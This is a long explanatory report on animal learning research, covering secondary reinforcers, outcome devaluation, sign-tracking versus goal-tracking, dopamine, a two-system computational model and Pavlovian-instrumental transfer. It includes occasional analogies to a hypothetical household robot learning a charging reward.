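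Both views predict that animals will work for cues, so telling the views apart requires other evidence. Much of it comes from a procedure in which a pigeon pecks a key that can produce food during some periods but not others. The periods alternate without warning, but pecking a second key turns on a light that shows which kind is in effect. Pigeons peck the second key even though the light doesn't affect how much food they get.

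In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) gave pigeons two keys that turned on a light signalling food at different rates, while the supply of food itself stayed constant. The birds divided their pecks between the keys roughly in proportion to how often each produced the light. Pigeons divide their pecks between two sources of food in the same way, which suggests that learned and primary rewards work alike. But a bird that used the light only as a signpost to food could also prefer the key that produced it more often, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

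The traditional view holds that a light gains value because it comes before food. This view has some trouble with lights that come before a period without food, which by the same reasoning should become unattractive and discourage the pecking that produces them. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* discusses this difficulty and contrasts the traditional view with the idea that animals value information for its own sake, whether or not it signals food.

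Shahan's main evidence was about persistence. According to behavioural momentum theory, how fast an animal responds is separate from how well its responding resists disruption, and resistance is the better measure of how much reward has strengthened the behaviour. Experimenters measure resistance by, for example, feeding pigeons before a session and seeing how far their pecking falls relative to its usual rate. Richer food rewards make pecking more resistant. Shahan and Christopher Podlesnik found that pigeons pecked faster for lights that signalled food when those lights came more often, but their pecking was no harder to disrupt. If the lights strengthened behaviour as food does, more frequent lights should also have made the pecking more resistant.

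In *Token reinforcement and resistance to change*, Thrailkill (2013) repeated the test with tokens in Shahan's own laboratory. The tokens were small boxes on a touchscreen. Pigeons pecked a key to make them appear, and later pecked the boxes to get food. The key was one colour in periods when tokens came often and another when they came less often. The results did not match either view's predictions. The rate of tokens had no consistent effect on how fast the birds pecked, but when Thrailkill fed them beforehand, pecking for the more frequent tokens declined slightly less. Thrailkill calls this weak support for the traditional view. The support may be even weaker than that, because birds that earned more tokens could exchange them for more food, so the periods with frequent tokens were also associated with more of the primary reward.

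There is also evidence that food itself can act as a signpost. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment in which pigeons that had received food in one place could get the next food only somewhere else. The birds moved, though they should have stayed where they were if food simply strengthened the action before it. This supports Shahan's doubts about strengthening in general, but it also means that acting as a signpost doesn't by itself distinguish a cue from a primary reward.

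A cleaner way to separate the two views is to make the animal stop wanting the food. An animal that follows a cue only as a sign of food should then lose interest in the cue. If it will still learn a new action to get the cue, the cue has some value that does not depend on whether the animal currently wants the food.

### After the reward stops

The simplest change an experimenter can make is to stop following the cue with the reward, which psychologists call *extinction*. The test for a secondary reinforcer is itself a form of extinction, because no food comes when the rat presses the lever and hears the tone. The tone's value should therefore fall while the experimenter is measuring it. The rats that poked their noses to get a lever once paired with alcohol did so less and less over the four tests, and the capuchins gave up on their cancelled token.

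A signal can keep its value much longer if the reward was unreliable. In 1957 Donald Zimmerman taught thirsty rats that a buzzer came before water, then gradually made the water less frequent until most buzzes brought none. He then gave them a lever that sounded the buzzer after only some presses. Although the rats never got water for pressing, they kept pressing through many sessions.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a buzzer that brings water one time in ten settles at a tenth of the value of one that always brings it, if the learning rate is the same for water and no water. It should therefore stop working sooner once the water stops. The usual explanation for why it lasts longer instead is that the rat can't easily tell that the water has stopped. If water had always followed the buzzer, a single buzz without water would be a clear sign. If water had followed one buzz in ten, the rat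 would need to hear 29 buzzes in a row without water before the chance of such a run under the old arrangement fell below 5 per cent (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the lever sounds the buzzer on only one press in ten, that takes about 290 presses.

By this calculation, a rat that wanted only water and weighed the evidence sensibly would keep pressing for a very long time. Zimmerman's result is sometimes taken as evidence that a secondary reinforcer can become durable in its own right, but slow extinction may instead show that the animal has learned little about the fact that the buzzer no longer leads to water.

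### After the reward turns bad

Devaluation avoids this problem because it changes how much the animal wants the reward without changing the link between cue and reward. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) found that animals still learned a new action to get a cue after the reward it predicted had lost its appeal.

Burke and colleagues obtained the same result. After their rats had learned that a cue came before flavoured pellets, half ate the pellets in their home cage and immediately received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The others had the injections and the pellets on different days. After two or three rounds, the first group refused to eat the pellets, while the second group still liked them. Both groups then got the two levers. They preferred the pellet cue to the control cue, and the experimenters found no difference between the groups.

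This is hard to explain if the cue only signals the pellets. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the rats' preference for the cue was modest (p = 0.043) and the experiment could easily have missed a partial reduction after the food was spoiled. But two laboratories found the same thing. The approach test gives a similar result. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that rats keep going to a lever that predicts sugar water even after sugar water has made them ill.

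Burke and colleagues concluded that a cue can gain a general good feeling that is no longer tied to any particular reward. They also wanted to know if rats would work for a cue that lacked this general value and only brought a particular reward to mind. To make such a cue, they used a variant of blocking with two flavours of pellet that rats liked equally. A light already predicted the first flavour. They then presented the light with a new sound and gave the rats the second flavour. The reward was as good as the rats expected, so the sound should have gained no general value. But the change of flavour was a surprise, so the rats could still learn that the sound predicted the second flavour.

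The rats worked as hard for this sound as for an ordinary food cue. There were only five rats, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, both views of secondary reinforcement are partly right. A rat may press for a tone because the tone reminds it of banana pellets, or because the tone itself has come to feel good. Spoiling the pellets should reduce the pressing only in the first case.

### Sugar water and salt water

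Devaluation experiments assume that the animal knows its reward has changed. If a reward has made the animal ill, it can learn this by tasting the reward once more. It is less obvious how an animal that has become thirsty knows that a drink is now more desirable. Two well-known rat experiments appear to give opposite answers, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares them in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

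Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them again. The lever and chain no longer produced anything, so the rats could rely only on their earlier experience. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though sugar water would now have been a much better reward.

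Before the training, other rats had extra sessions in the cage without the lever or chain, where they received pellets and sugar water from time to time. Rats that had these sessions while hungry later behaved just like the first group, but those that had them while thirsty later pressed the lever for sugar water much more than they pulled the chain for pellets. Apparently a rat has to drink sugar water when it is thirsty to learn how good it is then. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*.

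Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge used rats that had never been short of salt. Every so often, a lever slid out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds. As the lever withdrew, a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and soon reacted to the lever itself as something nasty; one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave them injections that produce a feeling of severe salt shortage. The rats had never tasted salt water while they needed salt, but when the lever next appeared, without any salt water, they ran over to it, jumped on it and gnawed it.

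The salt result is a problem for any theory in which the lever has a single stored value. Suppose that value was −1 after training. No salt water came during the test, so under the Rescorla-Wagner rule the value could only rise gradually towards zero. It could never become positive, let alone on the first trial.

Berridge and the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan explain the result by supposing that the cue makes the rat anticipate the salt itself, and that the brain judges the anticipated salt afresh according to the state of the body:

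value of lever = chance of salt after lever × present worth of salt

The injections leave the first term near 1 but change the second from negative to positive, so the value of the lever changes too, without any relearning.

Dickinson and Balleine explain their result by supposing that the part of the brain that plans actions has no direct access to the body's needs, and learns what an outcome is worth from the pleasure or disgust of consuming it in a particular state. Dickinson illustrates this with a holiday in Sicily, where he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

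The two explanations can be combined if bodily needs affect the pull of a cue directly but affect deliberate actions only through experience. Byrnes thinks this assumes that a distinction that matters to the experimenter, between cues that simply arrive and actions the animal chooses, also matters to the rat. He proposes that how close the reward is matters more.

In Byrnes's account, the brain makes two kinds of prediction. The first is a general estimate of how good a thought or plan is, which corresponds to learned value in this report. The second is a set of narrow predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to touch the tongue. Both kinds go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring is largely inborn. Byrnes supposes that this wiring includes a rule that if the body lacks salt and salt is about to arrive, whatever the animal has in mind is good.

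The general estimate can give value to steps long before the reward, which is how a person can be motivated to check the spelling in a job application. The narrow predictions fade within seconds, or after a few intervening steps. In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, the salt water came just as the lever withdrew, so the lever triggered a prediction of salt, and the inborn rule responded to that prediction. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, the rat had to press the lever, walk over to the drink, and push open a flap. At the lever, any prediction about drinking was too weak to reach the inborn wiring, so the rat had to rely on the general estimate, which no experience had trained to take thirst into account.

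Balleine's own data from 1992 give some support to this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry, but opened the flap often. Pressing the lever and opening the flap are both chosen actions, so the division between cues and actions doesn't explain why only flap opening changed at once. The smell of food behind the flap might explain it. However, a more systematic follow-up in 1995 again found that experience mattered less for actions close to the reward.

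In an experiment published in 1983, Dickinson and a colleague trained two groups of rats to press a lever a short walk from salt water. For one group, the lever opened the door to the salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself. For the other group, the lever opened the door to the plain water, and the door to the salt water opened by itself. When the rats were suddenly made short of salt, they immediately pressed the lever more. Both groups pressed equally, so the rats evidently didn't connect salt with the lever in particular, and the result is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it first appears. Byrnes suggests that the cage as a whole had come to predict salt, which put the rats in a state of general excitement, and they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on.

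Byrnes acknowledges that distance may not be the full explanation. The body may treat salt differently from sugar water, although he thinks the literature shows that incentive learning works the same way with salt. The rats may also have had more relevant experience than intended. When other researchers repeated the thirst experiment with weaker sugar water, the rats adjusted at once, perhaps because it tasted like the plain water they had always drunk when thirsty. Similarly, the salt rats could have once been slightly short of salt and eaten something slightly salty. A more direct test of Byrnes's idea would be to leave a long gap between the lever and the salt water. Salt-hungry rats should then take much longer to become attracted to the lever.

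In Burke and colleagues' experiment, a cue that had predicted food pellets kept its value even after the rats came to refuse the pellets. Lack of experience with the devalued pellets can't explain this, because the rats became ill from them over several sessions and so had tasted them again after the first illness. The result suggests that what a rat learns about a food doesn't automatically change the value of everything that once predicted it.

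### Money, misers and retired sailors

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people at first want money only for what it buys, but many come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their desire to spend it declines. He thought people could come to love virtue in the same way. Mill saw this as ordinary human psychology, and welcome in the case of virtue, but Marklund and colleagues showed how treating means as ends can ruin an artificial agent.

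In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a general theory of this, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. A man goes to sea to earn a living, and years later, rich and retired, he still longs for the sea. A craftsman still takes care over his work long after his income stops depending on it. Allport accepted that the new motive grew out of an older one, but he held that it no longer depended on the older one, just as a tree no longer depends on the seed it came from.

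Wolfe's chimpanzees offer little support for Mill. They worked less when they already had chips, ignored slugs that bought nothing, and switched to red chips when thirsty. Mill's miser should keep collecting even as his wish to spend fades. The best candidate for an animal miser is Trader, a capuchin at the San Diego zoo who had taken to offering visitors straw and stones in return for peanuts. A psychologist bought him and taught him to trade coloured poker chips, with each colour buying a different food. Trader wouldn't eat bread, but he sometimes handed over the green chips that bought it. He also sometimes offered yellow chips, which bought nothing, usually when he had just eaten plenty of his favourite food. Natural History concluded that he simply liked to trade. That is possible, but he was only one monkey, and he had long been getting peanuts for worthless objects.

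The devaluation experiments are better evidence for Allport. A rat that learns a new way to get a cue, even though it would refuse the food that gave the cue its value, has a motive that no longer depends on its original source. Long practice can have a similar effect on actions. In 1982 Christopher Adams found that rats with extensive training at pressing a lever kept pressing after he had devalued the food. Killeen, a psychologist at Arizona State University, describes such well-practised actions as becoming "motivationally autonomous" habits. On Byrnes's account, value has passed back from the food to the act of pressing, so the rat can feel like pressing without thinking of the food.

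But neither kind of autonomy has to be permanent. A learned value that has passed back to a cue or an action can guide behaviour after the reward has lost its appeal, but it can still be corrected whenever the animal expects something good and gets nothing. The animals in these experiments mostly gave up when rewards stopped, though slowly if the rewards had been unreliable. Allport's sailor seems to be different, since he still longs for the sea after decades ashore. He may, however, have found other rewards at sea, such as company or the use of a skill, and those would still sustain his longing.

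Money rarely loses its value in this way. A rat's tone stops being followed by food, but a miser's coins can still buy bread, so he never learns to value them less. Money also buys so many things that it stays useful when any one need is satisfied, unlike a chip that buys only grapes. The miser's attachment could therefore last a lifetime without being any stronger, or any more of an end in itself, than a rat's attachment to its tone. His attachment would be different if he kept working for years to collect a currency that the government had cancelled and that he knew no one would ever accept again. No animal in these experiments has clearly done anything comparable.

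## Why do some animals pursue the signal instead of the reward?

In the lever experiments, a rat gets its pellet whatever it does. Many rats still rush to the lever, sniff and gnaw it until it slides back into the wall, and then fetch the pellet. Psychologists call this *sign-tracking*, because the animal goes to the sign of the food. Other rats go to the food cup as soon as the lever appears, which is called *goal-tracking*.

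Meyer and colleagues pooled the records of 1,878 rats trained in this way for five days. They combined their measures of approach into a score for each rat, from −1 (only the cup) to +1 (only the lever). On the first day most rats favoured the cup, probably because the experimenters had already taught them to take food from it. By the fourth and fifth days the scores had separated into two clusters. The researchers classified rats that scored at least 0.5 as sign-trackers and those at −0.5 or below as goal-trackers. On average, rats in these two groups made only their preferred response on more than 80 per cent of trials. Rats with intermediate scores switched between the lever and the cup, often within the eight seconds that the lever was out. Meyer and colleagues admit that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, so "sign-tracker" is a convenient label for one end of a range.

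### Do goal-trackers learn less about the lever?

In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011) tested whether goal-trackers ignore the lever simply because they have not learned that it predicts food. They used two lines of rats that researchers had bred for about twenty generations according to how much the animals moved around in an unfamiliar place. The active line reliably becomes sign-trackers and the quiet line goal-trackers, so the experimenters knew in advance which response a rat would learn.

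In each session, the lever appeared 25 times, about 90 seconds apart, and a banana-flavoured pellet followed each time. Over twelve sessions, ten rats from the active line began going to the lever sooner and more often, while ten from the quiet line began going to the cup sooner and more often. Flagel and colleagues found no significant difference in how fast the two responses developed, although the difference in the number of contacts was close to significant (P = 0.08). Rats that received levers and pellets at unrelated times learned neither response. Touching a lever and putting one's head in a cup are not on the same scale, so this can't prove that both lines learned exactly the same amount. But the quiet rats had clearly learned that the lever predicted food, since they went to the cup when it appeared.

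The next day the experimenters gave the rats a forty-minute nose-poke test in which the only reward was a brief appearance of the lever. Rats from both lines preferred the hole that produced the lever, and poked it more than rats from their own line that had received levers and pellets at unrelated times. The effect was larger in the sign-trackers (P = 0.04), so the lever had become a secondary reinforcer for goal-trackers too, though a weaker one. Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel got the same result in 2009 with ordinary laboratory rats, so it doesn't depend on special breeding.

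The kind of cue matters as well as the kind of rat. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014), whose rats all went to the cup when a tone predicted food, also tested a lever and a tone that were always presented together, and found that the two gained different motivational properties. *Isolating the incentive salience of reward-associated stimuli* compares different cues within the same animals. All of the cues worked equally well as predictors of food, but only the lever became a strong secondary reinforcer. Cues can motivate goal-trackers too. Colaizzi, Flagel and colleagues write in *Mapping sign-tracking and goal-tracking onto human behaviors* that the surroundings in which a rat has taken a drug influence drug-seeking more in goal-trackers than in sign-trackers.

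### Dopamine and the pull of the lever

Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, over six days of training. In sign-trackers, the dopamine response to the lever's appearance grew and the response to the pellet shrank, as a prediction error should. Goal-trackers showed no such shift. The pellet kept triggering dopamine as an unexpected reward would, even though the rats were already waiting for it with their heads in the cup.

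They then gave other rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven sessions. Under the drug, neither line showed much of its usual response. Before the eighth session, all of the rats received an injection of salt solution instead. The 16 goal-trackers that had trained on the drug now went to the cup about as much as 10 goal-trackers that had never had it, so they had been learning even while the drug suppressed their response. The 22 sign-trackers that had trained on the drug still approached neither the lever nor the cup.

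Six sign-trackers and five goal-trackers from a commercial supplier showed the same dopamine patterns, so the recordings hold for ordinary rats. The drug experiment, however, used only the specially bred lines. Besides approaching the signal, the active line is more impulsive and more sensitive to drugs that act on dopamine. *Incentive salience attribution, "sensation-seeking" and "novelty-seeking" are independent traits* found that novelty-seeking and sign-tracking were unrelated in a large sample of rats not bred for activity. So flupenthixol might have affected the active line more strongly for reasons unrelated to sign-tracking.

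Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* reports experiments in which rats learned to approach a lever and to go to the cup when they heard a click. Blocking D1 dopamine receptors impaired learning of both responses, while blocking D2 receptors impaired only learning to approach the lever. Goal-tracking therefore seems to need some dopamine, but it is less easily disrupted than sign-tracking.

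In 2025 Ethan Herring, Sara Morrison and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh used light to switch off dopamine neurons in rats at the moment the sugar pellet arrived, as Neuroscience News reports in *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*. The rats learned to goal-track but not to sign-track, and some became sign-trackers a few days after the experimenters stopped switching off the neurons. This method is more precise than a drug that acts on the whole brain for an entire session, and the result shows that the dopamine released by the reward helps make the earlier cue attractive.

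Boosting dopamine when the pellet arrived did not make the rats learn to sign-track any faster, but when the experimenters stopped boosting it, the rats made no further progress for several days. Morrison compares this to giving a bigger reward and then taking half of it away. A prediction error explains why progress stopped, because an ordinary pellet was worse than the rats had come to expect. It doesn't easily explain why the boost failed to speed up learning, since a bigger reward should also have made the lever more valuable sooner. Morrison suggests that the brain adjusts its rate of learning to the size of the rewards it has been getting.

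### Losing food by pursuing the signal

A rat that gnaws the lever loses almost nothing, because the pellet will still be there. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams set up an experiment in which animals lost food by pursuing the cue. A disc on the wall lit up for a few seconds before a pigeon received grain. If the pigeon pecked the disc, the light went out and no grain came. The birds still pecked on many trials and lost a good deal of food. Food can't have rewarded the pecking, since every peck cancelled the food.

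The bird probably keeps pecking because it relearns the value of the light on the trials when it doesn't peck. Suppose it pecks on a fraction *p* of trials. Food then follows the light on the remaining 1 − *p*, and under the Rescorla-Wagner rule (with equal learning rates for food and no food) the value of the light settles at 1 − *p*. If the chance of pecking equalled the value of the light, *p* would settle at one half, where *p* = 1 − *p*, and the pigeon would keep losing half of its food. If it pecked less, food would follow the light more often, which would raise the light's value and make the pigeon peck more.

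Real pigeons do somewhat better than this, because they notice that pecking can lose them food. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each bird two kinds of trial. Pecking a red disc cancelled the food, while pecking a white disc made no difference. They matched how often food came in the two kinds of trial. The penalty influenced the birds' pecking but did not eliminate it.

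In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described similar trouble with a raccoon that had to drop coins into a container to get food. It could deposit one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had two, it rubbed them together, dipped them into the container and took them out again, much as a raccoon handles a crayfish before eating it. Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began to drop them on the way, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Making the pigs hungrier did not stop this. Colaizzi and colleagues cite an experiment in which sign-tracking rats kept approaching the lever even when touching it made them lose food.

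Wolfe's chimpanzees, by contrast, spent their poker chips readily. The difference may be that the Brelands' animals had started to treat the coins as food. If so, their trouble came from the particular behaviour the coins triggered, and an animal can value a token highly without having this problem.

### When the signal is another rat

Animals often respond to a cue much as they respond to the reward it predicts. In 1973 Herbert Jenkins and Bruce Moore filmed pigeons pecking at lit discs. When the light predicted grain, the birds pecked it as they peck grain, and when it predicted water, they made drinking movements at it. The response can also include behaviour that the reward never required. When other experimenters squirted water directly into pigeons' beaks, the birds had only to swallow, but they still went up to the light and treated it like a droplet or a pool, as they would when looking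 for water. This suggests that the cue is not simply a stand-in for the reward.

In 1975, William Timberlake and Douglas Grant tested the stand-in idea by using a live rat as the cue. The cue rat was strapped to a small platform that slid into the cage shortly before food arrived. If a cue took the place of food, the hungry rat in the cage should have tried to bite the cue rat. Instead, it approached, sniffed, and made social contact, such as pawing and grooming. It did less of this when the cue rat's arrival did not predict food, so the social behaviour depended on the pairing with food and not just on the presence of another rat. A block of wood that predicted food did not produce the same behaviour.

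Timberlake and Grant concluded that the pairing had activated a whole system of behaviour that rats use to get food. Rats often feed near one another, so another rat is a natural sign of food, and rats naturally respond to it socially.

A caretaker who comes before food is a cue of this kind. The experiment suggests that a learner that already has social behaviour can direct it at the caretaker because of the food, without separate training in how to treat others. The learner's behaviour would then depend heavily on what kind of object predicts the reward. It could become affectionate towards a person who comes before food, but would peck or gnaw at a flashing light that comes before the same food. A household robot has no such social behaviour unless its designers build it in. If they build in only a reward for charging, the robot might learn to approach Ana the same way it approaches a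 wall socket.

Even in rats, the behaviour may be less affectionate than it looks, because sniffing and pawing another rat is also a way to find out what it has been eating. Timberlake and Grant measured approach and contact, which is only one test of valuing. They didn't show that a rat would learn a new action to bring the other rat back, or that it would still seek the other rat's company when it was no longer hungry.

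### One system for objects and another for plans

*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) presents a computational model of how two rats with the same experience could come to pursue different things. Every rat in the model has two learning systems, and individuals differ mainly in how much each system influences their behavior.

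One system plans: it learns what each action leads to and where the food appears, then calculates how good each action is. The best action gets a score of 0, and every other action gets a negative score based on how far it falls short of the best. When the lever appears, the best action is to go to the cup, so that the rat is already there when the pellet drops. Going to the lever first is a detour, so it gets a negative score.

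The other system attaches values to objects. It uses the temporal-difference rule, but where the usual version stores a value for each moment, this one stores a value for the object that the rat is attending to:

*V*(object) ← *V*(object) + η × [*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(object)]

Here *V*(next) is the value of the best object the rat can turn to next. Whenever the rat goes to the lever or the cup, only the value of that object changes. The lever comes out only when food is on its way, so its value rises. The cup is always there, and between trials the rat sometimes looks into it and finds it empty, which lowers its value. The cup is therefore a poorer sign of food than the lever, even though the cup is where the food is.

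The model then combines the two scores for each action:

score = (1 − ω) × planning score + ω × *V*(object)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the planning system gives 0 to the cup and −0.1 to the lever, while the object system gives 0.5 to the cup and 0.9 to the lever. If ω is 0.1, the cup scores 0.05 and the lever 0, so the rat prefers the cup. If ω is 0.5, the cup scores 0.25 and the lever 0.40, so the rat prefers the lever. With these numbers, the preference switches at ω = 0.2. The rat chooses higher-scoring actions more often, but not always, so a rat near the switching point will alternate between the cup and the lever, as the intermediate rats do.

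Sign-tracking in the model depends on the separate values for objects. When Lesaint and colleagues instead paired the planner with an ordinary temporal-difference learner, which values whole situations, both systems learned the same values and favoured the cup. Changing ω therefore made no difference, and no simulated rat became a sign-tracker.

The model also explains the dopamine recordings differently. Flagel and colleagues inferred from the goal-trackers' steady response to the pellet that these rats were not learning from prediction errors. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* cites the pattern as support for the view that dopamine makes cues attractive and does not just track what they predict. In the model, goal-trackers do have prediction errors, but the errors never go away. Each time the rat finds the cup empty between trials, the cup's value drops, so the next pellet is again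 better than expected. The lever's value does not drop in this way, so a sign-tracker's prediction error moves from the pellet to the lever as usual. The model also reproduces the flupenthixol results, because in the model the drug stops the object system from learning but does not affect the planning system.

The model explains a lot with only two systems and a weight. Lesaint and colleagues set its parameters using only the approach behaviour of each group, then used the same parameters for the dopamine and drug data, which makes the fit more convincing. But the model fails in places. When experimenters injected flupenthixol into the nucleus accumbens of trained rats, sign-tracking declined and goal-tracking stayed the same, whereas goal-tracking increased in the simulated rats. The decline in real rats also began on the first trial, while the simulated rats had to relearn.

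The model predicts that longer waits between trials should produce more sign-tracking, since the rat has more time to find the cup empty. Colaizzi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment that found this effect. But in other experiments, animals learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, even without an empty cup to discourage them, so the model isn't the only possible explanation. Removing the cup between trials would be a better test. According to the model, the goal-trackers' dopamine response to the pellet should then disappear.

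The two systems can also account for the pigeons that kept pecking a light even though pecking cancelled their grain (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*). The planner can learn this and hold back, but the object system raises the light's value each time grain follows it. How much a bird pecks depends on the balance between the two.

### The badge, the socket and Ana

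Suppose Ana is at home all day but puts on her badge only when she is about to charge the robot. The robot passes her in the kitchen twenty times a day without being charged, so the value it assigns to her falls a little each time, as it does for the empty cup. The badge, like the lever, appears only when a reward is coming. The socket is always in the hall and usually has no power.

If the robot learned as these rats do, a high ω would make it follow the badge, even on evenings when a neighbour was wearing it. A low ω would make it wait at the socket. Neither robot is attached to Ana. The planner takes account of her only as a step towards a charge, and it would no longer need her if the charger started working by itself.

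Goal-tracking keeps an agent close to its built-in reward, which for the robot is electric current, so replacing sign-tracking with goal-tracking would not make the robot value Ana herself. For that, the designers need something like the object system, which can make a thing attractive beyond its usefulness to the planner. But that system gives the most value to whichever object best predicts the reward, which in this household is the badge.

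### Does a sign-tracker simply expect food?

In the account so far, the lever has its own value, built up over past trials. In a rival account, the lever makes the rat expect a pellet, and this expectation draws the rat to the lever. If so, devaluing the pellets should immediately make the lever less attractive.

Experiments disagree about how much devaluing the reward reduces sign-tracking. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* lists three sets of experiments in which devaluation affected sign-trackers less than goal-trackers, including the sugar-water experiment in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*. But in 2018 Derman and colleagues found that devaluation reduced sign-tracking, and they argued that expectation drives it. The salt-hungry rats that suddenly took to the salt-water lever also support this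 view. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explain sudden changes of this kind.

Pigeons may peck at a light even when this loses them food, but this behaviour doesn't favour either account. A bird that expects grain may peck at the most grain-like thing in view, whether or not the light has any value of its own.

Perhaps both processes operate in the same animal, and the result depends on which one an experiment measures. *Behavioural evidence for parallel outcome-sensitive and outcome-insensitive Pavlovian learning systems in humans* offers some support for this. In its four experiments, which combined conditioning with devaluation, some learned responses changed when the reward lost its value, while others did not. For the robot, the distinction matters most when its battery is full. It should then ignore the badge if expectation is what draws it there, but still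 follow the badge if the badge has a stored value.

### Sign-tracking in people

Researchers in Berlin and Dresden studied this behaviour in people by recording where they looked. They tested 129 men, all aged 18. A pattern and a tone came on at one side of a screen for three seconds, and after a pause a picture of a coin appeared on the other side, showing a win or loss of up to two euros. Each of the five patterns was paired with one fixed amount. The researchers measured whether, when the pattern signalled more money, a man looked more at the pattern or at the place where the coin would appear. They called the 43 men whose gaze most favoured the pattern sign-trackers, and the 43 whose gaze most favoured the coin's location goal-trackers.

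The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they learned. When they later had to choose the better of two patterns, sign-trackers were right 95 per cent of the time and goal-trackers 98 per cent. Brain scans detected a reward prediction error in the nucleus accumbens of the sign-trackers but not of the goal-trackers. A region at the side of the brain responded more strongly in goal-trackers than in sign-trackers to a different kind of error, which measures how unexpected an event is regardless of its value. A planner needs this kind of error to learn which events lead to which. The results resemble those from rats and fit the idea of two learning systems.

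The resemblance between the rats and the men is limited. The rats' scores formed two clusters, but the men's were spread broadly around zero, and the researchers created the groups by taking the top and bottom thirds. They could have formed such groups even if the men had differed only by chance. Chance would not easily explain why the groups also differed in their brain signals, though the reward signals were fairly weak and the researchers found none for losses. All the participants were men of the same age. They also lost no money by looking at a pattern, so the experiment did not show anyone giving up money to pursue a signal.

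Another experiment linked people's sign-tracking to their actions as well as their gaze. *Individual differences in the influence of task-irrelevant Pavlovian cues on human behavior* reports that a reward cue influenced sign-trackers' actions more than goal-trackers', even when the reward was no longer available. But when Colaizzi and colleagues reviewed the human research in 2020, they found very little of it compared with the work on rodents. Much of the interest in sign-tracking comes from the hope of predicting who is vulnerable to addiction. Sign-tracking rats relapse more readily when they see a drug cue, though goal-trackers develop similar behaviour if they have access to the drug for long enough.

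## How do reward cues influence actions they were never paired with?

The lever draws a sign-tracking rat towards itself, but a reward cue can also change how an animal acts elsewhere. In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a tone that predicts food makes a rat press a lever more, even though the rat learned to press without the tone. The tone speeds up different actions depending on which food it predicts.

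### Two sounds, two levers and two foods

Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, used two cues, two actions and two foods. In one stage, with the levers out of the cage, rats learned that a tone came with food pellets and white noise came with sugar water. In another stage, with no sounds playing, they learned that the left lever produced pellets and the right lever produced sugar water, each on about one press in ten. The order of these two stages varies between experiments. In the last stage, the rats could press a lever while the sounds played for the first time. The experimenters gave no food in this stage because it would have rewarded pressing during a sound, and they could not then have told transfer from new learning.

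The rats pressed the left lever more during the tone than in silence, and the right lever more during the noise. Psychologists call this *specific transfer* because the cue favours the action that earns the same reward.

In a second experiment, Corbit and Balleine added a clicker paired with a salty starch drink, which neither lever had produced. The clicker made the rats press both levers more. This is *general transfer*, in which a cue increases any action that earns a similar kind of reward. The table shows how pressing usually changes compared with silence.

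| Sound | Food it predicts | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Pellets | More | About the same |
| Noise | Sugar water | About the same | More |
| Clicker | Starch drink | More | More |

Oddly, the noise doesn't speed up pressing on the left lever. It predicts something the rat likes, just as the clicker does, so it should energise the rat in the same way. Corbit and Balleine suggest that when a sound reminds an animal of a food, it prompts the action that earns that food and suppresses the others. *The three principles of action* offers a possible reason. An action is worth taking only if the situation is right for it, it is likely to succeed and its result is worth having. On this hypothesis, the noise indicates a situation in which sugar water is available and pellets are not, so there is little point in pressing for pellets. The suppression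 isn't always complete, and in some experiments a cue for the other lever's food slightly increases pressing.

### Are they two processes or one?

Corbit and Balleine damaged part of the amygdala in some of the rats before training. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala lost specific transfer but kept general transfer, while rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala lost general transfer but kept specific transfer. Both groups learned about the sounds and the levers as well as the undamaged rats did. Rats with basolateral damage could also still tell the foods apart, since rats with the same damage in the first experiment ate less of a food they had just filled up on than of a different one.

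Each group had only 10 to 12 rats, and specific transfer was somewhat weaker after central damage than in undamaged rats, so the results don't perfectly separate the two regions' roles. But they resolved a contradiction between laboratories. One had found that basolateral damage abolished transfer, while two others had found that only central damage did. The first had used two levers and two foods, and the others a single lever and a single cue. The nucleus accumbens, a neighbouring region, is similarly divided. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, general transfer needs its core and specific transfer needs its outer shell.

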